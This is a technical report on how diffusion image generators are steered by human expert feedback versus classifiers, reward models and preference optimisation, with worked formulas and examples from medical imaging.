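# Human expert feedback versus automated reward signals for steering generative image models

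## How is an image generator steered, and where can the signal come from?

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures resembling those in its training data. Steering it means changing what it produces so that more of the pictures meet some further standard, and either a person or software has to judge which ones do. The person could be a pathologist who rejects synthetic images of blood cells that could not exist. The software could be a classifier (a network that assigns each picture to a category) or a general AI model that reads images and answers questions about them.

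The choice of feedback signal matters most where few people can spot a mistake, and medical imaging is the usual example. Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* that researchers want synthetic medical images to make data sharing easier and to fill out datasets on rare diseases. An image that looks right but is wrong can damage such a dataset without anyone noticing.

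### Diffusion models

Most research on steering concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. The idea dates from 2015, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) was the first paper to show that it could produce high-quality images.

Their training procedure is short. Take a real image x₀, pick a step number t at random between 1 and 1,000, and mix in the amount of noise that belongs to that step:

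x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, a random value for every pixel, and ā_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where nothing of the original image is visible. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that was added. Nobody has to label anything, because the training program added the noise itself and recorded it.

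Sampling runs the other way, starting from pure noise at step 1,000 and working down to step 1. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the sampler subtracts a small part of that estimate, then adds a little fresh noise except at the last step. Broad structure appears before detail. Newer samplers need far fewer steps.

Steering relies on the fact that the noise estimate equals the *score*, up to a scaling factor and a minus sign. The score is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, which is the direction in which to change every pixel so that the picture becomes more probable. A sampler that follows the score moves towards images like those in the training set. If a second direction is added at each step, pointing towards images some judge approves of, the sampler moves towards those as well. The same method works on flow-matching models, a closely related family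 that blends image and noise in a straight line. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) shows that the two families agree after a rescaling.

*Conditioning* steers a generator towards the image a user wants by giving the network a class label or text prompt as an extra input, so that it learns to remove noise in a way that suits that input. *Generative Models* (2026) shows that conditioning changes only the denoising, not the noising. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing generator further, on new data or towards a new objective, and permanently changes its weights.

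### What makes an image implausible

A generated image can fail in several ways that are easy to confuse. It may be unattractive, as when it shows a blurred, badly stained cell that could still exist. It may be off-prompt, meaning that it shows something the user did not ask for, even if it does so well. Or it may be implausible, meaning that it could not depict a real instance of what it is meant to show, however realistic its texture.

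Sun and colleagues had a pathologist check synthetic images of bone marrow cells on seven points: cell size, the shape and size of the nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to surrounding cytoplasm, the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the pattern of the chromatin, inclusions, and granules. For example, a band neutrophil (a young white blood cell) should have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, and a lymphocyte should have dense, clumped chromatin. The paper shows eight synthetic cells that each did well on standard measures of realism but that the pathologist rejected for faults such as the wrong colour or a misshapen nucleus.

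The line between off-prompt and implausible blurs when a generator produces a flawless lymphocyte under the label "monocyte", which is a possible cell but not a possible monocyte. Sun and colleagues treat this as one kind of implausibility, and a cell of the right type with impossible features as another. The two kinds should be kept apart because software that sorts cells into types has an obvious way to catch the mislabelled lymphocyte but not the impossible features.

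People may also dislike an image that matches its prompt. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes such images as "on-condition but off-preference". Researchers developed many of the methods for steering generators to address this problem, and then borrowed them to reduce implausible images.

### Signal source and steering mechanism

The phrase "human feedback" combines two decisions. The signal source is who or what judges the images, and the steering mechanism is the procedure by which a judgement changes the output. Four mechanisms cover most of the literature.

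*Guidance* adds the gradient of the signal to every denoising step without changing the generator's weights. *Selection* generates several images and keeps the best, and more elaborate versions discard unpromising candidates halfway through denoising. *Reward-based fine-tuning* changes the weights so that the generator's images score higher. *Preference optimisation*, or DPO, also changes the weights, but it learns directly from pairs of images in which someone has marked the better one. Fine-tuning on preferences is now routine in industry. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists several large image and video generators that were fine-tuned this way after their main training, including Stable Diffusion 3, MovieGen and HunyuanVideo.

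Nearly any source can feed nearly any mechanism, sometimes with an extra step in between.

| Signal source | Guidance | Selection | Reward-based fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or annotator | Only through a reward model trained on their labels | Directly, by keeping or rejecting finished images | Usually through a reward model | Directly, by choosing the better of two images |
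| Classifier | Directly, through its gradient | Directly | Directly, with the class probability as reward | By ranking pairs |
| Reward model | Directly, through its gradient | Directly | Directly | By ranking pairs |
| Vision-language judge | Only with access to its gradients | Directly | Directly, at some cost per image | By ranking pairs |

In this report, an expert is someone with professional training in what the image depicts, and an annotator is someone who rates images without that training. A reward model is a network trained to predict a judgement as a number. A vision-language judge is a general model that takes both images and text as input and is prompted to score or compare images.

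The top left cell, guidance from human feedback, is the difficult one. Guidance needs a derivative, which measures how the score would change if, for example, a pixel were slightly darker. People can't supply that, nor can they judge hundreds of denoising steps for every picture, so human judgement can be used for guidance only after a network has learned to imitate it. Automated scores can lack a derivative too. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* that many useful scores in molecular design come from physics simulations with no usable gradient, and they recommend selection methods there.

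The difference between human and automated feedback is therefore a matter of degree. Sun and colleagues describe their pathologist as a function that takes an image and a cell type and labels the image plausible or implausible, and they train a reward model to reproduce those labels. Once trained, the model runs without the pathologist, but it only approximates one person's judgement and may go wrong on kinds of image that person never labelled. The classifier on the automated side of their study also depends on experts, because haematopathologists had agreed on the cell type of every real image in the training set. But they judged only which type a real cell belonged to, not whether a synthetic cell could exist. So it is more informative to know what question people answered, and about which images, than to know whether a human was involved.

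Distinguishing the source of a signal from the mechanism that applies it also matters when interpreting experiments. If a study applies an expert's verdicts through fine-tuning and a classifier's verdicts through guidance, and the expert's verdicts lead to better images, the cause could be the source, the mechanism, or both.

### The distribution that steering aims at

The mechanisms look unalike, but most of them aim at the same target. Write p(x) for the probability that the unsteered generator produces image x, and r(x) for a score between 0 and 1, such as the estimated chance that x is acceptable. The steered generator should then produce each image with probability proportional to

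p(x) · r(x)^w

where w sets the strength of the steering. At w = 0 the signal has no effect. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, use this form with r learned from a person's yes-or-no labels. In classifier guidance r is the classifier's probability for the wanted class.

Uehara and colleagues write the target as p(x) · exp(reward/α), which is equivalent if the reward is log r and α is 1/w. This is the distribution with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty, weighted by α, for differing from the original generator. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Reinforcement learning with that penalty has this target as its exact optimum. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*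 (2025) explains that preference optimisation converges in theory to the same distribution, with the reward implicit in the preference pairs.

A crude way to apply the formula is to generate images and keep each one with probability r(x)^w. The kept images follow the target distribution exactly. Suppose 60 of every 100 generated images are plausible, and the signal scores plausible images 0.9 and implausible ones 0.2. At w = 1, the procedure keeps an average of 54 plausible images and 8 implausible ones, so 87% of the kept images are plausible. At w = 2, it keeps an average of 48.6 and 1.6, which raises the share to 97% but discards about half of all the images.

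A signal that gives 0.9 to both good and bad images discards them at the same rate, so the share stays at 60% whatever w is. The realistic case lies in between. For example, a signal might detect the flaws in half of the implausible images but miss those in the other half.

| Score from the signal | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | Very large w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if plausible, 0.2 if implausible | 60% | 87% | 97% | near 100% |
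| 0.9 for both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 if plausible, 0.2 for half of the implausible, 0.9 for the other half | 60% | 71% | 74% | 75% |

The last row has an upper limit. Stronger steering removes the flaws that the signal detects and then stops helping, because no value of w can separate images that get the same score. The quality of the signal's source sets the limit, and the steering mechanism only determines how close the generator gets to it.

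In practice, the mechanisms only approximate the target. Keeping and rejecting finished images is exact but wasteful, and it becomes impractical when acceptable images are rare. Guidance takes less computation, but Lai and colleagues show that a guided sampler does not in general draw from the target, even with perfect scores and arithmetic. How closely fine-tuning matches the target depends on how well the optimisation succeeds.

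*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) works in the opposite direction, starting from two finished diffusion models and finding the reward that would turn one into the other. With no approximation error, exactly one function does this through guidance, up to an added constant. With real networks the paper could only approximate that function, but the reward it extracted by comparing Stable Diffusion with a safer version gave lower scores to harmful images. In principle, then, a change made by retraining can be extracted as a reward and applied to a different generator through guidance, which is decent support for treating the source of the signal and the steering mechanism as separate choices.

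### FID, precision, recall and coverage

Raising w makes the images less varied, even when the signal is good. If a signal scores two equally plausible and equally common kinds of cell 0.9 and 0.6, the first kind makes up 60% of the pair's combined output at w = 1, 69% at w = 2 and 88% at w = 5, though every image is still plausible. Studies of steering therefore report how varied the images are as well as how good they look, and four measures recur.

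The *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and records the activations of a late layer as a list of numbers for each image. It then compares the mean m and covariance C of the generated set with the mean m_r and covariance C_r of the real one:

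FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C·C_r)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. FID combines quality and variety in one number. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found two settings of a face generator with almost equal FID, although one made good faces with less variety and the other made varied faces, nearly all of poor quality.

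Their *precision* and *recall* measure the two separately. Each image becomes a point in the feature space of a pretrained network. Each real image is surrounded by a sphere that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, so the spheres are small where real images crowd together and large where they are sparse. Together, the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside this region. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region built the same way from generated images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use k = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. Both figures rise with k, so values from studies with different settings are not comparable.

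Recall can overrate a generator that produces a few outlier images, because the spheres around those images are very large and can contain real images that the generator never came close to reproducing. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing recall with *coverage*, which puts the spheres around the real images and measures the share of those spheres that contain at least one generated image. With the paper's settings (k = 5, 10,000 real images and 10,000 generated ones), a perfect generator should score about 0.97.

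All four measure resemblance in the feature space of a general-purpose network, not plausibility. The term "precision" can also be confusing, because Yoon and colleagues use it for the share of generated images that a human annotator accepts. The 60%, 87% and 97% in the worked example are precision in this sense, and a nearest-neighbour calculation would not necessarily reproduce them.

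## How does classifier guidance work, and what does the classifier know?

Classifier guidance takes its signal r(x) from a classifier and leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so one generator can work with any number of classifiers.

### The modified noise estimate

Let y be the wanted class and x_t the noisy image at step t. Bayes's rule gives

p(x_t | y) ∝ p(x_t) · p(y | x_t)

The first factor belongs to the generator. The second is the probability that a classifier assigns to y when its input is the noisy image. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the pixels turns the product into a sum:

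∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term on the right is the score, which the diffusion model already supplies as −ε/√(1 − ā_t), with ε now standing for its noise estimate. Substituting this and multiplying through by −√(1 − ā_t) gives the modified noise estimate that Dhariwal and Nichol derived in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021):

ε̂ = ε − w · √(1 − ā_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

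The guidance scale w is the exponent in the target p(x) · r(x)^w, because w · log r is the logarithm of r^w. Bayes's rule corresponds to w = 1.

One step of a deterministic sampler runs as follows. The diffusion model estimates the noise in x_t. The classifier computes log p(y | x_t), and backpropagation, the same calculation that trains neural networks, gives its derivative with respect to every pixel. The sampler subtracts the scaled gradient from the noise estimate and uses the result to predict the clean image:

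x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂) / √ā_t

It then mixes x̂₀ with ε̂ in the proportions that belong to the next, less noisy step.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 at a step where ā_t = 0.64, its noise estimate is 0.2, the classifier's gradient is 0.1 and w = 2. The modified estimate is 0.2 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the predicted clean value rises from 0.475 to 0.565. If the next step has ā = 0.68, the pixel moves to 0.511, compared with 0.505 without guidance. The difference is small, but the sampler applies guidance at every step.

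Samplers that add fresh noise at each step instead shift the mean of the distribution from which they draw the next image. The shift equals w times the gradient times the variance of that noise. This method assumes that the classifier's log-probability changes linearly within each step, so it is accurate only when the steps are small.

### Classifying images that are mostly noise

For much of the sampling run, x_t is too noisy for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs to recognise anything, so its gradient is useless. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on images with the same noise as the generator's training images and gave it the step number as a second input.

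That requirement rules out most existing classifiers. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a way around it, which is to predict the clean image from x_t, feed that prediction to an ordinary classifier, and differentiate back through both networks. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) found that at the noisier steps, an off-the-shelf classifier used this way was better calibrated than one fine-tuned for noise, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

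This method's weakness is that the predicted clean image is an average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t. Early in sampling, this average is blurry, so it too is unlike the classifier's training images. In *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026) compare several methods of this type on a benchmark for generating images of a requested class. Four earlier methods succeeded on 32% to 50% of images, and their own succeeded on 54%. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) cites evidence that classifiers trained only on clean images are also more prone to *adversarial gradients*, which raise the classifier's output without making the image look more like the class.

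### More realistic images, less variety

Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using one generator trained with class labels and one trained without them.

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
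| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The FID of 4.59 beat the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of the older adversarial type, and helped establish diffusion models as the better technology. Raising the scale to 10 improved precision slightly more but lowered recall to about half its unguided value.

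In the second row, guidance at a scale of 1 made the FID worse. By Bayes's rule, this scale should have turned the generator trained without labels into one for the wanted class, with an FID near the 10.94 of the generator trained with labels. Dhariwal and Nichol report that the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the wanted class, although the images visibly did not match it. Raising the scale fixed this and brought the probability close to 100%. So the classifier's gradient fell well short of the exact one, and the usual practice of setting w well above 1 began partly as a way to compensate.

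General-purpose generators soon moved to a simpler method. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the classifier and instead blanked out the label for a random share of the training images, with 10% or 20% working best. The same network then learns to estimate noise both with the label and without it, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, y) − w · ε(x_t)

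The difference between the conditional and unconditional estimates replaces the classifier's gradient, because by Bayes's rule p(y | x_t) is proportional to p(x_t | y) / p(x_t). Setting the guidance weight w to 0 gives the ordinary conditional generator.

Ho and Salimans also examined whether classifier guidance improves FID merely by fooling the network that FID relies on. That network was trained to classify images, so a sampler that follows a similar classifier's gradient might fool it. Classifier-free guidance follows no classifier's gradient but traded variety for quality in the same way, so the gains from guidance were not just an artefact of FID. Its best FID on 128-pixel ImageNet was 2.43, against 2.97 for classifier guidance. However, it runs the large network twice per step, and the two methods performed about equally when given the same computation.

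By 2025 classifier-free guidance was the standard method, as Koulischer, Handke and colleagues note in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025). Classifier guidance is still used to impose conditions that the generator never had as inputs. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) notes that the classifier-free method cannot do this without retraining. *Uni-Classifier* (2026) still trains a guiding classifier on the noisy internal representations of Stable Diffusion. Dandapanthula and Boffi's *Are we really tilting?* (2026) lists current uses of guidance, including protein design, drug design, and text-to-image systems steered by learned models of human preference.

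### A one-dimensional case

Suppose that an "image" is a single number x, that the generator's output follows a standard normal distribution, and that log p(y | x) rises in a straight line with slope 1. (A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the line has to flatten somewhere. Assume this happens far to the right.) The target distribution is then

exp(−x²/2) · exp(w · x) ∝ exp(−(x − w)²/2)

which is a normal distribution with the same spread and its mean at w. At w = 3 the samples centre on a value that the unguided generator exceeds about 0.1% of the time. If the classifier learned from 10,000 examples distributed like the unguided output, it saw very few of the kind that guidance now produces.

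| Region | Unguided samples | Expected training examples | Guided samples, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above 2 | 2.3% | 228 | 84% |
| x above 3 | 0.13% | 13 | 50% |
| x above 4 | 0.003% | 0.3 | 16% |

The classifier has no data above x = 4, so its rising score there only extends a line fitted to lower values. Suppose x measures some feature of a cell, and no real cell exceeds 3.5. Guidance at w = 3 would raise the share of impossible samples from 0.02% to 31%, and the classifier would score those samples highest.

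Only the generator's own term, −x²/2, limits how far guidance moves the samples, and the generator is least accurate where training data are sparse. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) simulated a similar case, using a two-peaked distribution and a reward for landing near a point in its right-hand tail. At large guidance scales, the samples gathered around that point and barely resembled the original distribution.

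Practical samplers can go further than the formula. Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed a reward that peaks at a chosen value a and falls off with the squared distance from it. With a standard normal generator and a strength of 1, the exact target has its mean two-thirds of the way from 0 to a and a variance of 0.33. A common shortcut estimates the final reward from one simulated finished image. It carries the mean about 8% past a and shrinks the variance to 0.14. The reward in this calculation is known exactly, so the overshoot comes entirely from the sampler. (The straight-line example escapes this error because its slope is the same everywhere.)

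### Features that separate the classes

A classifier learns to tell which class an image belongs to, on the assumption that it belongs to one of them. Bayes's rule shows what this means for the gradient:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

Here p(x) covers all the classes in the classifier's training data. If a feature is equally common in every class and unrelated to the features that differ, it contributes the same amount to both terms and cancels. For example, the nucleus lies inside the cell in every type of white blood cell, so a cell-type classifier's score need not fall when a generated nucleus extends outside the cell. A horseshoe-shaped nucleus does distinguish a band neutrophil from most other cells, so the gradient pushes nuclei towards that shape, and a high scale may exaggerate it. Sun and colleagues' study of bone marrow cells uses this kind of classifier.

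A classifier can be highly confident about an image that could never occur. Suppose two classes are equally common, and an image has a probability density of 10⁻⁹ under the wanted class and 10⁻¹² under the other. Neither class would ever produce the image in practice, but the correct probability for the wanted class is 99.9%.

Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect with three clusters of points in a plane. As they increased the guidance scale, the samples for each class moved away from the other two clusters and packed into smaller regions. *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, for simple mixtures, strong guidance drives samples to the boundary of the target class.

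Even a perfect classifier gives no guidance on features that all classes share, so guidance will not help much if the generator often gets those features wrong. Real classifiers also neglect many of the features that do separate the classes. According to *Generative Models*, classifier-free guidance produces better images because a classifier may ignore most of its input as long as it predicts the label, whereas p(x_t | y) depends on the whole image. Experiments in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) suggest that this neglect arises because, once a classifier can label its training images confidently from an incidental cue, its errors become too small for it to learn the features that define the class.

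A classifier's gradient is even less reliable than its label. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. For example, if the log-probability of a one-dimensional input x has a correct slope of 1, adding a ripple of 0.01 · sin(1000x) changes its value by at most 0.01, which would hardly ever change a label, but changes its slope by up to 10.

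One remedy is adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from images altered to fool it. The gradients of such *robust* classifiers tend to change features that people associate with the class. This should make guidance less erratic, but the gradients still reflect only the difference between classes. The danger is easy to overstate for photographs, since Dhariwal and Nichol found no adversarial examples when they raised the guidance scale tenfold with their noise-trained classifier.

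A second classifier of the same kind cannot certify the results either. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* discusses this problem for generated pictures of 143 bird species. The usual validity check is whether a classifier names the right species, so a picture can pass without looking like a real bird. The paper therefore also uses FID to compare the generated pictures with about 90,000 real ones.

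### Overestimated scores outside the data

Drug design is a good test of how guidance behaves outside the training data, because researchers can compute a molecule's properties and compare them with the predicted score. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on ordinary molecules to predict a score combining how well a molecule binds to a target protein and how easy it is to synthesise. They then used the network to guide a diffusion model towards unusual molecules.

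Guidance inflated the predicted score while making the molecules less drug-like and harder to make. For one target protein, only 0.03% of the guided molecules met all the criteria for a promising new compound, compared with 4.7% from the same generator without guidance. Nguyen and colleagues then added a correction that repeatedly moves the predicted finished molecules back towards ones the diffusion model can plausibly produce, and the share rose to 22.7%.

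This is strong evidence that a guide can do harm where it has no data, but it probably overstates the danger for images. The experiment steered towards rare molecules, where the problem should be worst. In the image benchmark, which didn't steer towards rare samples, the same correction raised the success rate only from 48% to 54%, and FID got worse.

### Classifiers trained on reward labels

In this derivation, y can be any yes-or-no event whose probability a network can learn, not only a category such as "neutrophil". *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a numerical reward r(x), scaled so that it never exceeds zero, and lets y be "yes" with probability exp(η · r(x)). The target of guidance towards "yes" is then p(x) · exp(η · r(x)), which matches Uehara and colleagues' target with η in place of 1/α.

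For a noisy image, the right probability is the average of exp(η · r) over the finished images the unguided generator might make from it, where r is the reward of each finished image. Oertell and colleagues train a small classifier to predict which of several reward ranges the finished image will fall into, and calculate this average from its prediction. Users can change the strength η afterwards without retraining.

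The method also addresses the shortage of data in the one-dimensional case. A classifier trained only on unguided images will steer the sampler into regions that its training set barely covers. Oertell and colleagues therefore guide the sampler with the current classifier up to a random step, let the unguided generator finish the image, score the result, add it to the training set and retrain the classifier. Repeating this adds labelled examples in the regions where guidance leads, which in the one-dimensional case would be around x = 3 and beyond.

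One reward was the LAION aesthetic score, a network's prediction of how highly people would rate an image's looks. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance raised the median score from 5.62 to 6.31, while generating several images and keeping the best reached 6.11. Guidance added almost no time per image, and its images stayed closer to the original distribution than those of two competing methods at the same reward, but they drifted towards the look of illustrations. When the reward favoured small file sizes, the generator shrank the subject, moved it to the edge of the frame or simplified the scene.

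The aesthetic score comes from human ratings, so classifier guidance can use human judgement. A network trained on people's judgements of plausibility could replace the aesthetic scorer, as Yoon and colleagues showed with a few minutes of labelling. Its gradient could then respond to features that every valid cell must have. The network would need to give graded scores, however. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that if the reward jumps from bad to good between two well-separated clusters, practical guidance leaves the split at 50:50, because the reward has no slope to follow. Keeping the best of five samples instead gets the right cluster 97% of the time.

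Retraining the classifier on guided images helps it match the aesthetic network's scores more closely, but it cannot correct the scores themselves, and the network may also be wrong about unusual images. Retraining is harder with a human expert, who could judge those images directly but would have to provide new labels for every round, whereas scoring thousands of images with a network takes almost no effort.

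## How do human judgements become a signal, and how many are needed?

A training program cannot use a remark such as "that nucleus looks wrong", so whoever judges the images has to answer in a fixed form, and the signal can contain only what that form records.

### Forms of judgement

The simplest form of human judgement is a yes-or-no label on a single image. It works for judging plausibility, because a cell either could exist or could not. Such labels are also quick to give. Yoon and colleagues gave about 900 in 15 minutes. However, they don't show how serious a fault is or where it is in the image.

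To produce a preference pair, a rater sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. People can do this even when nobody can define what makes an image acceptable. But the choice doesn't show whether either image is acceptable, so if both show impossible cells, one still wins. Some laboratories let raters reject all the images. For the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators picked the best and worst of several images, but could instead report that all of them were unsatisfactory. Ranking more images at once yields more pairs. For example, ranking nine images yields 36.

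Raters can also grade each image, usually from 1 to 5. Grades measure how good an image is, but people use the scale differently. In the evaluation for *FestDPO* (2026), fifteen people graded 320 images, and the average correlation between two raters was only 0.35 for match to the prompt and 0.32 for looks. Single grades were noisy, but when each rater's grades were averaged over many images, all fifteen raters put the same generator first on both criteria.

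A checklist records which requirements an image fails. In *Z-Image* (2025), a report on another image generator, software split each prompt into elements such as objects, attributes and positions, and raters clicked the ones the image got wrong. The score was the share of elements satisfied. This average works for measuring how well an image follows its prompt, but it is a poor measure of plausibility. A cell that passes six of the pathologist's seven points in Sun and colleagues' study would score 0.86 even though it could not exist.

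Finally, a rater can mark the faulty region, so the training program can attribute the error to specific pixels. *PrefPaint* (Bui, Phung and colleagues, 2026) describes medical experts annotating the areas of a synthetic image that do not match real observations, but its interface collects only a "like" or "dislike" for the whole image.

Researchers disagree about whether people should compare images or grade them. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) holds that comparisons are often more reliable. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on comparisons and another on grades, used both to fine-tune their generator, and found that grades gave better images with fewer artefacts. Their evidence is a handful of example images. The instructions also differed, because graders scored clarity, lighting and structural correctness,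 while raters who compared images had to prioritise how well the images matched the prompt. This difference could explain the result just as well as the choice between grades and comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn preference pairs into a score, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every image x has a hidden score r(x), and that the chance of a rater preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

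P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A neural network supplies the scores. For each pair, with x_w the winner and x_l the loser, training reduces

L = −log σ(r(x_w) − r(x_l))

The loss is 0.69 when the network gives both images the same score, 0.13 when it scores the winner 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores the loser 2 points higher. If 60% of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When raters disagree, the network therefore learns to score the two images as close in quality.

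That reading is doubtful when raters disagree because they value different things. Suppose 60% prefer a vivid image of a hand with six fingers and 40% prefer a dull image of a normal hand. The trained model will score the six-fingered hand higher, and more labels of the same kind will only make that ranking more certain.

The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between them, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the loss cannot show whether a set of images is good or bad overall. A Bradley–Terry model can rank images, but deciding which to reject requires other labels.

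Yes-or-no labels avoid this problem. With y = 1 for an accepted image and y = 0 for a rejected one, the network learns a probability of acceptance by reducing

L = −y · log r(x) − (1 − y) · log(1 − r(x))

For grades, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted grade and the rater's. Xu, Gao and colleagues have a vision-language model assign a probability to each grade from 1 to 5 and use the probability-weighted average as the reward, so 60% on grade 4 and 40% on grade 3 gives 3.6.

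### Guided and resampled generation

Researchers apply these judgements to a generator in four main ways, including guidance and resampling. Guidance works as it does with a classifier, except that the probability of acceptance, r(x), replaces the class probability, so the target is p(x) · r(x)^w. Resampling keeps only the finished images that the reward model scores above a threshold, so its target is p(x) restricted to those images.

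### Reward-weighted likelihood

Another option is to continue the generator's ordinary training on its own scored images, multiplying each image's loss by its reward:

L = E[ r(x) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² ]

Here c is the prompt, ε_θ is the noise estimate of the network being trained, and E is the average over images, steps and noise. The reward sets how much each image counts, from nothing at 0 to fully at 1. If rewards are never negative, this method can't push the network away from bad images. It ignores an image that scores 0 and slightly reinforces one that scores 0.2.

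Ignoring bad images would be enough with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, because the optimum would be p(x) · r(x), in which images with zero reward have zero probability. But real fine-tuning is short and starts from a network that already produces bad images. The loss does not push the generator away from six-fingered hands, so the generator stops drawing them only if learning about normal hands happens to displace them. Giving bad images negative weights is not a simple fix, because squared error has no upper limit and the loss could therefore fall without limit.

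In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained on accepted and rejected images together without changing the loss. They added "Weird image." to the start of each rejected image's prompt. At sampling time they used the same words as a negative prompt, so that classifier-free guidance steered away from what the network had learned to associate with them.

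### Reinforcement learning and reward backpropagation

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the original generator p_ref:

E[r(x)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The penalty is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with β in place of Uehara and colleagues' α. Laboratories now often use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores them. The training program then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four images with rewards 2, 3, 3 and 4 get values of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the last image more probable and those that led to the first less probable, with a cap on the size of each change. This requires every step to have a probability, so the sampler adds random noise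 even if it normally runs without any.

Each round needs scores for newly generated images, which is why a reward model nearly always takes the place of a human rater.

If the reward model is differentiable, backpropagation is more direct. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) run most of the denoising normally, stop at a random late step, and have the generator predict the finished image in a single step. They score that prediction and pass the reward's gradient back into the generator's weights. They stop late because, in a 40-step run, their scores distinguished good images from bad only after about step 30.

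Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it beats generating more images and choosing among them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used human checks to compare single images from a generator trained with reinforcement learning with images that a vision-language model had picked from 16 samples of the untrained generator. In one comparison, the trained generator's share of correct images was 2.3 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 2.5 points lower to 7.0 points higher. This suggests that selection can come close to reinforcement learning for anyone who can generate 16 images per prompt.

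### Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation skips the reward model. It starts from the known optimum of the objective above, which is p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log(p*(x) / p_ref(x)) + constant

The constant is the same for two images with the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Substituting the generator's own probabilities for p* turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the generator:

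L = −log σ( β · log[p_θ(x_w) / p_ref(x_w)] − β · log[p_θ(x_l) / p_ref(x_l)] )

This is DPO, which researchers first developed for language models. A diffusion model cannot easily compute p_θ(x), because countless denoising paths lead to the same image. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the probabilities with denoising errors. Let d(x) be the squared error of the network in training minus that of the original network, on the same noisy version of x. Then, with the remaining constants folded into β, the loss is

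L = −log σ( −β · [d(x_w) − d(x_l)] )

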